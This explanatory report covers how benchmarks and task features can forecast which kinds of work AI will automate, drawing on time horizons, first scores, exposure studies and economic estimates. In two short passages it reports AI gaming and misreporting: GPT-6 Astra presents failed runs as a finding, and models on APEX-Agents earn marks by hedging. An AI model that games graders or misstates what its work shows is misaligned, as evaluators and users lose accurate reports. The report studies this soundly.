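The two scores for GPT-6.2 Astra differ by 30 points because of the set-up. The software around a model controls what information it receives and what it can store between moves, so poorly suited software can hide an ability the model has. But engineers who know what a test involves can build some of the solution into the software. The standard score is therefore better for comparing models, and the adapted score is better for judging what a company could achieve if it assigned engineers to one problem.

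A forecaster who saw scores below 1% in March might have guessed that this kind of learning was many years away. The result supports Erdil's warning that a score near zero contains no useful trend, but it doesn't show that AI will learn work in general as quickly. These games give the quick feedback that Narayanan thinks legal work lacks, and nobody can generate clients by the thousand for work such as redesigning bathrooms.

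### Professional work with a checkable answer

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Exam*, collected work from a much wider range of occupations. More than 250 experts contributed projects they had already completed, often over days or weeks, in 55 fields of computer-based work. The benchmark first appeared in June 2026. It contains 1,490 tasks, of which the researchers have published about a tenth. An agent works on a remote computer with the profession's own software, and a program compares the result with the expert's. The researchers sorted the public tasks into three tiers:

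| Tier | Tasks | What it contains | Best share completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 67 | Work that agents can already partly do | 38.1% |
| Full-Spectrum | 55 | At least one task from each of the 55 fields | 23.6% |
| Last-Exam | 38 | The hardest work, which most agents can't complete | 2.6% |

GPT-5.5 with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, did best overall, completing 24% of the tasks. The 2.6% on the hardest tier is one task out of 38. A low score on that tier, which attracts the most attention, is almost guaranteed because the researchers describe it as the work that agents fail. The Full-Spectrum tier is a fairer first trial because it is meant to represent every field. Its results probably still overstate what AI could do in those fields as a whole, since every task needs an output that a program can check. For example, the researchers would reject "design a role-playing game with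 monsters" but accept a task to reproduce an existing game.

The researchers examined the failures of one model, Claude Opus 4.7, and found that about three quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. The agent often lacked specialist knowledge and improvised a program instead of using the software a professional would use. This suggests that many tasks were hard because they were unfamiliar, which more training could change. The researchers also sorted the fields into 13 broader groups, where scores ranged from above 55% of the available marks in computational mathematics to below 25% in education. Each group averages only about a dozen public tasks, though, so a few odd tasks could noticeably lower its score.

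By November the best agent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, completed 45.9% of the tasks in a revised version of the exam, according to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*. Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 followed at 43.4%. The revised version has 122 public tasks, and no model appears in both sets of results, so some of the rise from 24% could come from the change of tasks. But there was also progress within the revised version, where GPT-5.6 Sol completed 30.3% and the later GPT-6 Astra 42.6%, both using Codex. Snorkel AI doesn't divide the new scores by tier, so it's unclear from them whether AI has begun to finish the hardest work.

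| Benchmark | First best score | Later best score | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5%, October 2025 | 15.8%, July 2026 | Tools, time, budget and a critic |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | Under 1%, March 2026 | 79%, November 2026 | – |
| Agents' Last Exam | 24%, June 2026 | 45.9%, November 2026 | The set of tasks |

Scores rose the most on the benchmark with the lowest first score, so a first score is a poor guide to how long a task will remain too hard for AI. Scores rose faster on the two benchmarks that a computer can mark than on the one that needs human judges. Three benchmarks are far too few to establish a rule, but we would expect this difference if developers progress fastest where they can check a model's attempts automatically.

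### Why 65% is a failing mark

Epoch's trials used ordinary work from its own office. In February 2026, as Epoch AI reported, its researcher Anson Ho spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get AI to do each of three tasks from his job:

- Claude Code rebuilt a website for *GATE*, Epoch's economic model. The site worked, but many of its predictions were badly wrong.
- Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article from supplied data. After giving it about 40 comments, Ho thought it would be easier to start again.
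- ChatGPT Atlas copied an article into a newsletter's editing page, but made up the footnotes.

Ho gave AI an even chance of succeeding at the website by late 2027, the copying by mid-2028, and the article by around the end of 2028. He thought the article was much easier than the website for a person, but expected AI to succeed at it later because good writing is hard to measure and less profitable than good code. He chose the three tasks because he expected them to be difficult for AI, so its failure at all three doesn't mean it would have failed at everything he does.

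The larger trial in October covered five kinds of work, and the best models met 65% of the requirements. Hong and colleagues explain that this doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, because the requirements it meets may be the easy ones and a single serious failure can ruin the rest. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models, it gave them too little room to respond, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those blanks as an important finding about the models' abilities, so its conclusion was wrong even if the experiment met many requirements.

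Agents with similar average marks can also complete very different shares of their tasks. GPT-5.5 with Codex averaged 64.7% of the marks on the Near-Term tier of Agents' Last Exam, almost the same as the best models at Epoch. But it fully completed 38% of its tasks, while the models at Epoch completed none of theirs. Suppose every task has 20 requirements. One agent meets 13 of them every time, and another meets all 20 on 38% of tasks and about nine on the rest. Both average about 65%, but only the second can take over any of the work, in this case more than a third.

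An AI's unfinished work can still be useful. If a task takes an employee five hours and she can correct the AI's version in three, she saves two hours. But she has to find the mistakes first, and mistakes like GPT-6 Astra's are easy to miss because the report looks complete.

Epoch now partly automates the basic charts that Fable 5.1 can usually make, but the model failed at a harder task that most people would also call making charts. When the researchers asked it to design a graphic and gave it many examples of Epoch's style, it included too much information, while a human designer produced something simple. The newer models in Hong's November trial also fell short on the rest of the work.

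### Choosing experiments

In one test, AI did better than human experts at choosing experiments in AI research, which might seem to depend on an expert's intuition. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) used eight open-ended research tasks. A model or a human expert designed the experiments and drew conclusions from them, and the same coding agent ran them for everyone. The researchers measured how much computation each participant's experiments needed to make progress. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts.

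Efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Projecting this trend back from October puts the December 2025 models at roughly a quarter of the best expert's efficiency, so a first trial then would have looked like another failure.

This seems to conflict with Epoch's finding that models suggest promising research directions but struggle to turn them into workable experiments. However, the two trials may have measured different parts of the job. At Epoch, GPT-6 Astra had to set up its own experiment and got a practical detail wrong. In *TasteVal*, a separate agent handled the practical side, so a model with good ideas could do well even if it would have carried them out carelessly. If so, AI can be better than experts at choosing research and still fail to complete a research project by itself, and no single trial can show whether AI can do research in general.

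### Whether a good score carries over

AI models started out much stronger on OpenAI's GDPval benchmark than on the Remote Labor Index. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues already described the best models as close to human experts on GDPval. They attributed this to its focus on kinds of work that many professions share, such as writing, searching the web and administration. GPT-5.2 later matched industry experts on GDPval but completed only 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

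Both benchmarks consist of realistic paid work and compare AI's output with a professional's. A forecaster who had seen only GDPval would have concluded that AI could do most professional tasks on a computer, while one who had seen only the freelance benchmark would have concluded that it could do almost none. The results differ partly because the freelance projects involve much more design, video and 3D modelling, and partly because they are longer and require a finished product.

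A fairer way to test whether a score carries over is to try models on new tasks of the same kind. Mercor wrote such tasks for GDPval, and models scored 13 to 27 points lower on them. A model that scored 70% on the original would score between 43% and 57% on the new tasks. Most of the ability carried over, but a forecaster who relied on the original score would have overestimated how well models do very similar work.

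The drop has at least two possible causes. Developers may have trained their models, deliberately or accidentally, in ways that suited the original tasks, or the new tasks may have been harder. Testing models released before GDPval could help distinguish these causes. Those models can't have been trained for it, so any drop in their scores would indicate how much harder the new tasks are. If newer models' scores dropped further, the difference would roughly measure how much training had fitted them to the original tasks.

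Scores can fall much more when the tasks also become longer. GPT-5.5 with Codex solved 82% of Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an agent does by typing commands. It completed only 23.3% of the professional tasks in Agents' Last Exam that can also be done by typing commands. Sun and colleagues describe these tasks as substantially harder. Knowing how to use the tools was evidently not enough to complete them.

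### Tests made from what AI can't do

To avoid saturation, benchmark designers look for tasks that current models fail. Snorkel AI, which makes many such tests, titles its collection *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved*. Choosing tasks this way is sensible for tracking progress, but it makes low first scores nearly inevitable, and those scores can be mistaken for evidence that untried work is hard.

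Suppose a company has 1,000 tasks. A model always succeeds at 500 of them, succeeds half the time at 200, and never succeeds at 300, so on average it completes 60%. A designer runs the model once on each task and builds a benchmark from the roughly 400 it fails. These are the 300 it never completes and about 100 of the 200 it sometimes completes. A later model can do all 200 of the uncertain tasks and 100 of the 300 that the first model never completed.

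| Model | Share of all 1,000 tasks | Share of the 400 benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, when the designer chose the tasks | 60% | 0% |
| Old model, run again | 60% | 12.5% |
| New model | 80% | 50% |

The benchmark makes AI look completely incapable at first, and then makes progress look much faster than it was. Some of that apparent progress occurs without any improvement in the AI, because the old model passes 50 tasks by luck on another attempt.

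New versions of a test have a similar effect. GPT-5.5 solved 82% of an earlier Terminal-Bench, but its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved only 34.6% of version 3.0 because the test had become harder. Epoch's trial also became harder when the researchers dropped the chart task. If they had kept it, they couldn't have reported that AI failed at everything they tested.

This problem affects some first scores more than others. ARC Prize looks for puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI, so a score near zero in March was the intended result. Mazeika and colleagues left out freelance projects that involved talking to clients, working in a team or waiting a long time for results. They also left out back-end programming, which covers the parts of software that users don't see, because judges couldn't easily inspect it. AI would probably have done badly at the first three and rather well at the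 last, so it is hard to say whether these choices raised or lowered the score. But AI failure wasn't one of their criteria for choosing projects, so their 2.5% is better evidence than the ARC Prize score that unfamiliar work was hard for the models of 2025.

A benchmark designer can also select tasks by value, as Kan and colleagues did. They criticise GDPval and Agents' Last Exam for choosing fields by their share of the economy or from O\*NET, and point out that many tasks aren't worth the price of running Fable 5.2. Selecting by value is a good way to compare expensive models, but scores on chip design and quantitative trading won't help much in estimating how much ordinary office work AI can do.

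### Training for the test

Once a benchmark exists, developers can train for it. *Sage-A1.5* (2026), which introduces an AI model, describes an example. Its developers saw a shortage of good tasks as a bigger obstacle to training agents for real work than the model itself. So they wrote a few dozen tasks by hand and had AI agents develop them into new ones, which other agents checked. They chose Agents' Last Exam as their benchmark for this kind of work and evaluated the model on the part that agents can do by typing commands.

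Sun and colleagues argue that progress in a field tends to speed up once it has a widely used test with checkable answers, citing ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures that played this role in computer vision. They have kept about 90% of their tasks private, and Mazeika and colleagues published only ten of their 240 projects. This prevents a model from memorising the answers, but a developer can still train it on thousands of similar tasks.

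Such training can be legitimate, because a model that practises reading company accounts may get better at it, and its higher score would then be accurate for that work. But the score wouldn't show that AI had improved as much at everything else. By Mercor's count, benchmarks cover about 5% of O\*NET's tasks. If a year's training raised success by 40 points on those tasks and by 10 points on the rest, the average over all tasks would rise by 11.5 points, while published scores would rise by 40.

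Models can also learn habits that earn marks without improving the work. Mercor (2026) found in early July that models were raising their scores on its APEX-Agents benchmark by hedging heavily. An accountant who gives a client three possible tax bills hasn't done the job, even if one of them is right. Mercor changed the test to stop giving marks for noncommittal answers. Claude Fable 5.1 stayed in first place with 68.6%, but other models changed rank, so some of the earlier differences between them had reflected how they answered as much as what they could do.

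First scores avoid most of this problem, because developers haven't yet had a chance to practise on the new test. They would be more useful if researchers produced them regularly and in the same way. For example, a group could draw 200 untested tasks at random from O\*NET each year, without first checking whether AI fails them, and record how many the best model completes on its first attempt. If that share rose each year, AI would be getting better at work nobody had prepared it for. Agents' Last Exam partly meets this need, since Snorkel AI says its organisers will release a new set of public tasks about every six months. But those tasks are limited to ones that experts submit and a program can check, so even steadily rising scores would not show progress on the work that is hardest to mark.

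## What predicts whether an untried task will be hard

A first trial is the best evidence about a new kind of work, but trials are expensive, and most of O\*NET's 18,797 tasks have never had one. Forecasters would like to judge a task's difficulty from its description, and have looked at how long the task takes a person, how long evolution has been refining the skills it uses, how easily someone can check the result, how much unwritten background knowledge the worker needs, and which mental abilities it requires.

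### How long the task takes a person

METR's time horizon rests on the idea that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest took seconds, such as picking out a certain type of file from four names. Others took hours, such as making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster. The researchers timed skilled people on most of the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful attempts as each task's length. They then ran each AI model about eight times per task and fitted a curve:

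log-odds of success = β × (log *h* − log *t*)

Here *t* is the task's length, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the right-hand side is zero, so the model has a 50% chance of succeeding.

If β is 1, the odds of success are *h*/*t*. A model with a 12-hour horizon then has odds of 4 to 1 on a three-hour task, or an 80% chance of success. The table applies the same formula to stricter requirements.

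| Required success rate | Odds | Longest task for a model with a 12-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 12 hours |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 3 hours |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 38 minutes |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 7 minutes |

Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, so the second row is about right. The last two rows are extrapolations. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives no 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

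Epoch AI points out that real work often requires success rates of 95% or more, so a firm can't delegate every task up to the headline time horizon. But people also failed about half of their attempts at one-hour tasks, although the pay scheme may have encouraged some to give up early.

Task length predicts difficulty quite well across the whole range. In the original data, it accounted for 83% of the variation in average success rates. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's later results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, using a flexible curve to relate length to difficulty. Difficulty for AI hardly rose with length between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily for shorter and longer tasks. Length is therefore almost no help in predicting which of two untried tasks is harder for AI if one takes five minutes and the other 25, but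 it is more useful if one takes an hour and the other a week.

Tasks of similar length also differ a great deal in difficulty. METR reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at around a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If length alone determined difficulty, it would have had a roughly even chance at each one.

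### Whether METR can still measure the newest models

The horizon was two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 and about 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. In January 2026 the longest was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, and Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) called her forecasts for software much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

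The 95% confidence interval for that estimate was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR was running out of hard tasks. Cotra notes that only 19 of its tasks would take a person more than eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of those at least once. METR now warns on its page that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

METR therefore added longer and more open-ended tasks, and published new results in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, repeats a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons now double every 3.6 months. If these second-hand figures are right, horizons are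 growing about tenfold a year.

The growth rate of time horizons is more trustworthy than any one model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human task times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while the horizons could change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons also depend on statistical choices, and METR (2026) reports that fixing one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

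### Whose time, and at what work

A task's length depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors problems from METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The contractors' times matched AI's success rate much better than the maintainers' times did. So anyone judging an untried task by its length should estimate how long it would take a skilled newcomer, which is usually longer than it takes the person who does it now.

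Horizons also vary widely between fields. Epoch AI cites a rough calculation that chess programs of the early 1990s would have had horizons of hours or days, but nobody could have inferred from this what else computers could do at the time. In 2025 the best AI systems completed just over 40% of a set of simple computer chores that took people a median of 112 seconds, though they succeeded at hour-long programming tasks about half the time. On the freelance projects of the Remote Labor Index, length didn't predict failure.

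OpenAI's records of its own agents allow a comparison with real work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October the agents completed an estimated 46% of research assignments that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. A curve like METR's drawn through the two October figures gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes, both far below a working week.

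Naam (2026) emphasizes this gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He estimates that benchmarks implied an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September, 133 times the figure from inside OpenAI, which works out at 12 minutes. But Naam got the 26.7 hours by converting scores on Epoch's capability index into time horizons, not from a METR measurement, and the conversion could be wrong. Some real assignments may also be impossible for anyone, and if more than a fifth were, no agent could reach an 80% success rate.

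The OpenAI figures suggest that the kind of work matters more than its length. Doubling the length of an assignment lowered the success rate by about 11 percentage points. The success rate was 79% for monitoring a training run and 25% for writing the code that serves a finished model to users. Length may explain some of that difference, but the two jobs clearly differ in difficulty even at the same length.

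### How long evolution has worked on the skill

In December 2024, Erdil tried to use biology to predict the order in which tasks would be automated. He had concluded that people still did better than AI wherever the brain had better algorithms. He expected those algorithms to be best at skills that were old enough for natural selection to have improved them, and where being good at the skill made a large difference to survival and reproduction.

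Sight and movement have both properties. Basic communication is old too, but Erdil argues that an animal gains little by communicating well if others of its species do it badly, so selection barely improved it. Abstract reasoning is too recent for selection to have improved it much. Developers can also make up for a poor algorithm with a lot of data, so he expected AI to master a skill early if evolution had done little to improve it and plenty of examples existed.

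He suggests a way to spot such skills without knowing their history. When a trait has been under strong selection, nearly everyone ends up good at it. Some people may be ten times as productive as others at mathematical research for genetic reasons, but nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as anyone else's. So a wide gap between the median and the best performers, among people with equal training, suggests that AI will learn the skill early. We tend to assume the opposite because we call a task easy when everyone can do it.

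The signal is hard to use because few people have equal training in anything and the size of the gap depends on how it is measured. The best sprinters run less than twice as fast as an ordinary fit adult, so the gap is small in speed, but they win every race. The signal also fails in Erdil's own examples. He thought the gap was wider among managers than among software engineers, which implies that AI would automate management first, but AI is much further along in software. Erdil had expected a shortage of data to hold management back. He may well be right, but that would mean the availability of data predicted the order, rather than the gap.

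### Erdil's list, two years on

Erdil expected AI to partly or fully automate four kinds of work earlier than the rest, and to take longer to automate jobs that need dexterity.

| Forecast in December 2024 | Evidence by late 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract reasoning in mathematics | Proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and many other open problems; 94% on FrontierMath | Right |
| Abstract reasoning in science, including AI research | AI chose experiments more efficiently than experts, but people still set the priorities | Partly right |
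| Software engineering | Many well-specified projects done; success on real assignments uneven | Largely right |
| Novels, music and digital art | Good images and sound, weaker design and long writing, few measured tests | Unclear |
| Parts of senior management | Almost no tests | Can't be scored |
| Mechanics, plumbers and surgeons later | No comparable progress | Right so far |

Mathematics is the most impressive entry, since the AI researchers surveyed a year earlier had predicted that the solution to a famous open problem was decades away. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch's mathematics index but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's software index. The top two fields on Erdil's list have advanced at nearly the same time.

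By early 2026, AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that translates code into a form a processor can run), each of which would take a person weeks or months. Cotra notes that the results weren't perfect and that the agents were given very precise instructions. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still decide which ideas to pursue. Erdil had forecast only the reasoning parts of research, so this mostly supports his forecast.

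He expected AI to make managers much more productive without replacing them. To check this prediction, someone would have to compare managers who use AI with similar ones who don't, over a period long enough to see the results of their decisions.

The list did well, but this supports the evolutionary explanation less than it seems to, because mathematics and software are not only recent skills but also the two fields where a computer can most easily mark the answer. Cases where the age of a skill and the ease of marking it lead to different predictions are more useful. Recognising objects in photographs is an extremely old skill, yet machines became good at it around 2012, a decade before they could write a decent essay. By then, researchers had millions of labelled pictures for a program to learn from. Choosing a research direction is a recent skill with no quick way to mark the answer,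 and AI remains weak at it.

A task can be easy to check and still hard to automate. Anyone can see whether a pipe leaks, but robots still can't do plumbing. This may be because plumbing relies on perception and movement, which evolution refined over millions of years and which are hard to reproduce in a machine. Another possible reason is that each practice attempt uses up pipe and a robot's time, while a failed proof uses only computation.

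### How easily someone can check the result

Developers improve models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes successful attempts more likely. This requires a way to judge whether each attempt succeeded.

The verdicts also have to be accurate, especially when success is rare. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at a hard problem and ten are right. A checker that accepts those ten but also 5% of the failures rewards about 50 wrong answers, so about five out of six rewards reinforce a mistake. Such errors are rare when checking a program with good tests or a proof in Lean, but they are common when judging a business plan, and it may take years to find out whether the plan works.

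Checking helps even without further training. If a model finds a correct proof in one attempt out of ten, 22 attempts give it a 90% chance of finding at least one, and the checker can identify it without anyone having to read all 22.

*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of METR's November tests that had no automatic marking. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. We would expect these results if ease of checking matters, since the same models could finish much longer programming tasks.

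But the models were also improving at this work. METR rated designs from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and those of newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar". A design that only just meets the standard can still be useless to the people who asked for it. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

In 2025, Jack Morris said that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis before it could reliably plan him a weekend in Boston. He was at least half right. AI has proved the hypothesis, but whether it can reliably plan the weekend is uncertain because nobody seems to have tested it strictly. Computers could check the proof, but only Morris can judge whether he enjoyed a weekend, and he can do so only afterwards, at most 52 times a year.

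A mathematician who commented on the Second Thoughts essay objected to the assumption behind the joke. The commenter argued that anyone who proved such a conjecture would need to manage complexity, exercise judgment and have new ideas, all abilities the essay had listed as missing from AI, but conceded that a machine might prove it by something closer to brute force. Either way, a single result isn't enough to infer general abilities. Claude may have used judgment that didn't carry over to Epoch's office work, or it may have done without judgment, in which case other checkable problems may also be solvable without it.

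How easily a result can be checked doesn't always predict how hard the task will be for AI. It is easy to tell whether a shirt is folded well, yet robots were bad at folding for years. Chatbots learned to write fluent prose mainly by predicting the next word in existing text, which didn't require anyone to grade their writing. Ease of checking therefore seems to be a better predictor of how fast AI will improve once developers start working on a task than of how well it will do at first.

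### Context and mess

Shortly after METR's first results, Epoch AI asked why people still wrote their own emails when AI could do hour-long tasks. One of its researchers reviewed emails he had received and noted why AI couldn't have answered them. For an email about a possible job, AI had no information about whether he was interested or when he was free. For a follow-up to a conversation about a project, it had no record of what he and the sender had said. Giving people advice on working in Epoch's field required firsthand knowledge of the work. Only a request for feedback on a specialist topic required expertise that AI lacked.

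In most of these cases AI could have written the sentences but lacked the information it needed. Some of that information, such as a calendar, is easy to supply. To supply the rest, the researcher would have to record his private conversations, which would create obvious problems for everyone he talks to. Participants in the discussion behind the Second Thoughts essay thought that AI would need better learning and memory before it could pick up such information on the job, and expected this to be among the last problems solved.

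Forecasters can test whether an AI failed a task because it lacked information or ability by giving a skilled stranger the same files and instructions. If the stranger succeeds, the AI lacks an ability, but if the stranger fails too, the task needs context, and the AI's failure is no evidence about its skill. Kwa and colleagues' contractors were such strangers, and the AI models did about as well as the contractors' times predicted.

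Real tasks are also messy in ways that more files won't fix. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as a situation that changes while the agent works or a resource that can run out. Among tasks of equal length, models did worse on the messier ones. But their scores rose at a similar rate on the messier and less messy halves, with no sign of a plateau on the messier half, so messiness may delay automation by a fairly steady amount. All of those tasks were scored automatically, though, and none was as messy as running a department. In later work, METR found that scores dropped substantially when it judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

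### Rating a task's demands

A single measure, such as length or messiness, can't explain why GPT-5 always succeeded at one two-hour task and always failed at another. ADeLe, a method that Lexin Zhou, Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues introduced in 2025, rates each question on 18 scales. Each scale measures how much the question demands of one thing, such as logical reasoning, attention to detail, knowledge of natural science, or modelling what other people think. A language model assigns the ratings by following written rules. Ratings start at 0, and 5 is already a very high demand.

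The same scales also describe AI models' abilities. If a model usually answers questions correctly when they need level 3 logical reasoning but fails about half of those that need level 4, its ability on that scale is about 4. To predict the result on a new question, a program compares the question's 18 demands with the model's record. Suppose a model is at level 4 in quantitative reasoning and level 2 in modelling other minds. It will probably manage a tax calculation that needs level 3 quantitative reasoning but fail at a negotiation that needs level 4 in modelling other minds, even if both tasks take a person an hour.

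Zhou and colleagues rated about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks and tested 15 models. A program that used these ratings correctly predicted success or failure about 88% of the time for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. It also did better than programs that relied on patterns in the questions' wording, especially on tasks and benchmarks it had not seen in training. This is the closest anyone has come to what a forecaster needs, which is a prediction for a task before AI has tried it.

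How impressive 88% is depends on how often the models succeed. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly, always predicting success would be right 80% of the time. The questions were short exercises with known answers, taken from existing benchmarks. Narayanan argues that research in general covers the problems researchers found worth studying, and the same applies to these benchmarks. Nobody has shown that the method works for a week-long project, where an agent can fail because it loses track of the plan. The scales also don't measure dexterity or knowledge of a particular firm.

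### Two untried tasks compared

No one has reported trying AI on planning a child's summer or wiring a new house. The working times below are guesses, and the ability ratings are based only on reading the scales' descriptions, not on running the method.

| Predictor | Planning a child's summer | Wiring a new house | Which looks harder for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | Perhaps 5 hours | Perhaps 40 hours | Wiring |
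| Evolution | Mostly recent skills, such as scheduling | Old skills of sight and hand control | Wiring |
| Data | Few records of plans and how they turned out | Few records of hand movements | Neither |
| Checking | Partly a matter of taste, known months later | Electrical tests and an inspection | Planning |
| Context | Mostly in the family's heads | Mostly in the drawings and the regulations | Planning |
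| Ability scales | High demands for modelling other minds and tracking details | No scale for dexterity | No verdict |

Some rows matter more than others, so the tie in the row count doesn't mean the two tasks are equally hard. The family can remove much of the planning problem by answering questions and sharing a calendar. The wiring problem is harder to remove, because quick checks help only if a robot can practise cheaply, and every failed attempt wastes cable and damages the wall. Wiring also has to be more reliable, because a mistake can burn the house down, while a mistake in the plan makes a child miss a swimming lesson. A robot that replaced an electrician would therefore need a success rate far above 99%.

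AI will therefore probably be able to plan a family's summer before it can rewire a house. That order could change if a good simulator let robots practise on millions of virtual houses, or if parents refused to share their diaries. Parts of a single job could also be automated at different times. Drawing up the wiring plan takes hours instead of days, follows written rules and involves no physical work, so AI may well do it long before a robot can pull a cable through a wall.

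## Estimating the share of work that remains

Estimating how much work is left to automate requires a figure for all tasks together, not just a prediction of which of two untried tasks AI will do first. Researchers have produced such figures by judging tasks from their descriptions, matching workers' skills to software on the market, asking experienced workers to grade AI's answers, and modelling how much more computation full automation would take. Their figures for what AI can do, or soon will, range from under 5% to 97%, mostly because they measure different things. None of these figures is a forecast of how many people will have jobs, which also depends on prices, demand and law.

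### Judging tasks from their descriptions

The best-known estimate of exposure comes from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. They counted a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes a person, at a quality the recipient would find just as good. Human raters and GPT-4 applied this rule to O\*NET's descriptions of work and sorted them into three groups:

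- not exposed
- directly exposed, if a chatbot alone would be enough
- exposed with extra software, if someone could build a suitable tool on top of the model

About 15% of tasks were directly exposed. With extra software, the share rose to 47% in the human ratings and 56% in GPT-4's ratings.

The work that remains includes part of the exposed tasks as well as the unexposed half. If all tasks had been equally long and every exposed task took exactly half as long as before, an exposure of 47% would save workers 23.5% of their time. The saving could be larger, because most of the tasks the researchers themselves labelled as exposed were ones where AI could do the core of the task or nearly all of it. But the researchers also guessed that real savings would fall short of the raters' estimates.

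The total is more reliable than the list of tasks behind it. GPT-4 and the human raters each rated about 15% of tasks as directly exposed, meaning that a chatbot alone would be enough, but they mostly disagreed about which tasks these were. Their ratings matched about 81% of the time, compared with the roughly 75% expected by chance. These figures imply that only about 5% of all tasks were rated as directly exposed by both.

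Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their raters knew language models well but came from a narrow range of occupations. The raters also mostly didn't know which occupation an activity belonged to. "Execute sales or other financial transactions", for example, applies both to a casino cashier who hands over money and to an online merchant who e-mails a confirmation. Nobody checked the ratings by giving the tasks to an AI system.

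### From exposure to economic output

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used exposure estimates to calculate how much AI would add to the economy over ten years. The method multiplies the share of tasks AI affects by the average saving on each. Erdil sets out the figures:

1. About 20% of tasks, weighted by wages, are exposed to language models.
2. Of those, 23% are worth automating. 20% × 23% = 4.6% of tasks.
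3. Automation cuts the labour cost of these tasks by about 30%. Labour is about half of their total cost, so the total cost falls by 15%.
4. 4.6% × 15% ≈ 0.7%.

So AI adds about 0.7% to output over the decade, and more than 95% of tasks stay as they are.

Erdil thinks this is a reasonable estimate for a technology he calls "LLMs, but better", meaning today's language models with fewer faults. But he objects that ten years is long enough for AI to learn tasks it can't do at all today, and he expects most of the gains to come from those tasks. The calculation, however, fixes the exposed share at what raters thought possible in 2023.

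Science shows how quickly that judgement can go out of date. Eloundou and colleagues found that occupations relying heavily on science and critical thinking were less exposed to language models. In March 2025, Erdil predicted the opposite for AI in general. AI has since proved the Riemann hypothesis and chosen experiments more efficiently than experts, so he was at least partly right.

The 23% is open to question too, because it comes from a 2024 study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues, and language models may have quite different costs. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a more detailed study by several of the same researchers, found that if each firm builds its own system, only about 11% of the work exposed to computer vision, measured by pay, is worth automating. That figure rises sharply if firms share a system. If a system costs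 $1 million to develop and saves each customer $20,000, no firm will build one for itself, but a supplier with 1,000 customers can recover the cost by charging each of them $1,000. Companies already sell language models this way, so an estimate based on one firm's costs is probably too low for language models.

The table shows how much the answer depends on the first two inputs, with the cost saving held at 15%. The 50% and 80% figures are illustrative.

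| Tasks exposed | Worth automating | Tasks automated | Gain in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 23% | 4.6% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 23% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| 50% | 80% | 40% | 6% |

Erdil's objection is a reason to prefer a lower row, but it doesn't determine which one. Firms' slow adoption of technology is a poor defence of the low estimate of 4.6% as a measure of what AI will be able to do, although it may mean that an ability AI gains in the eighth year will add little to output by the tenth.

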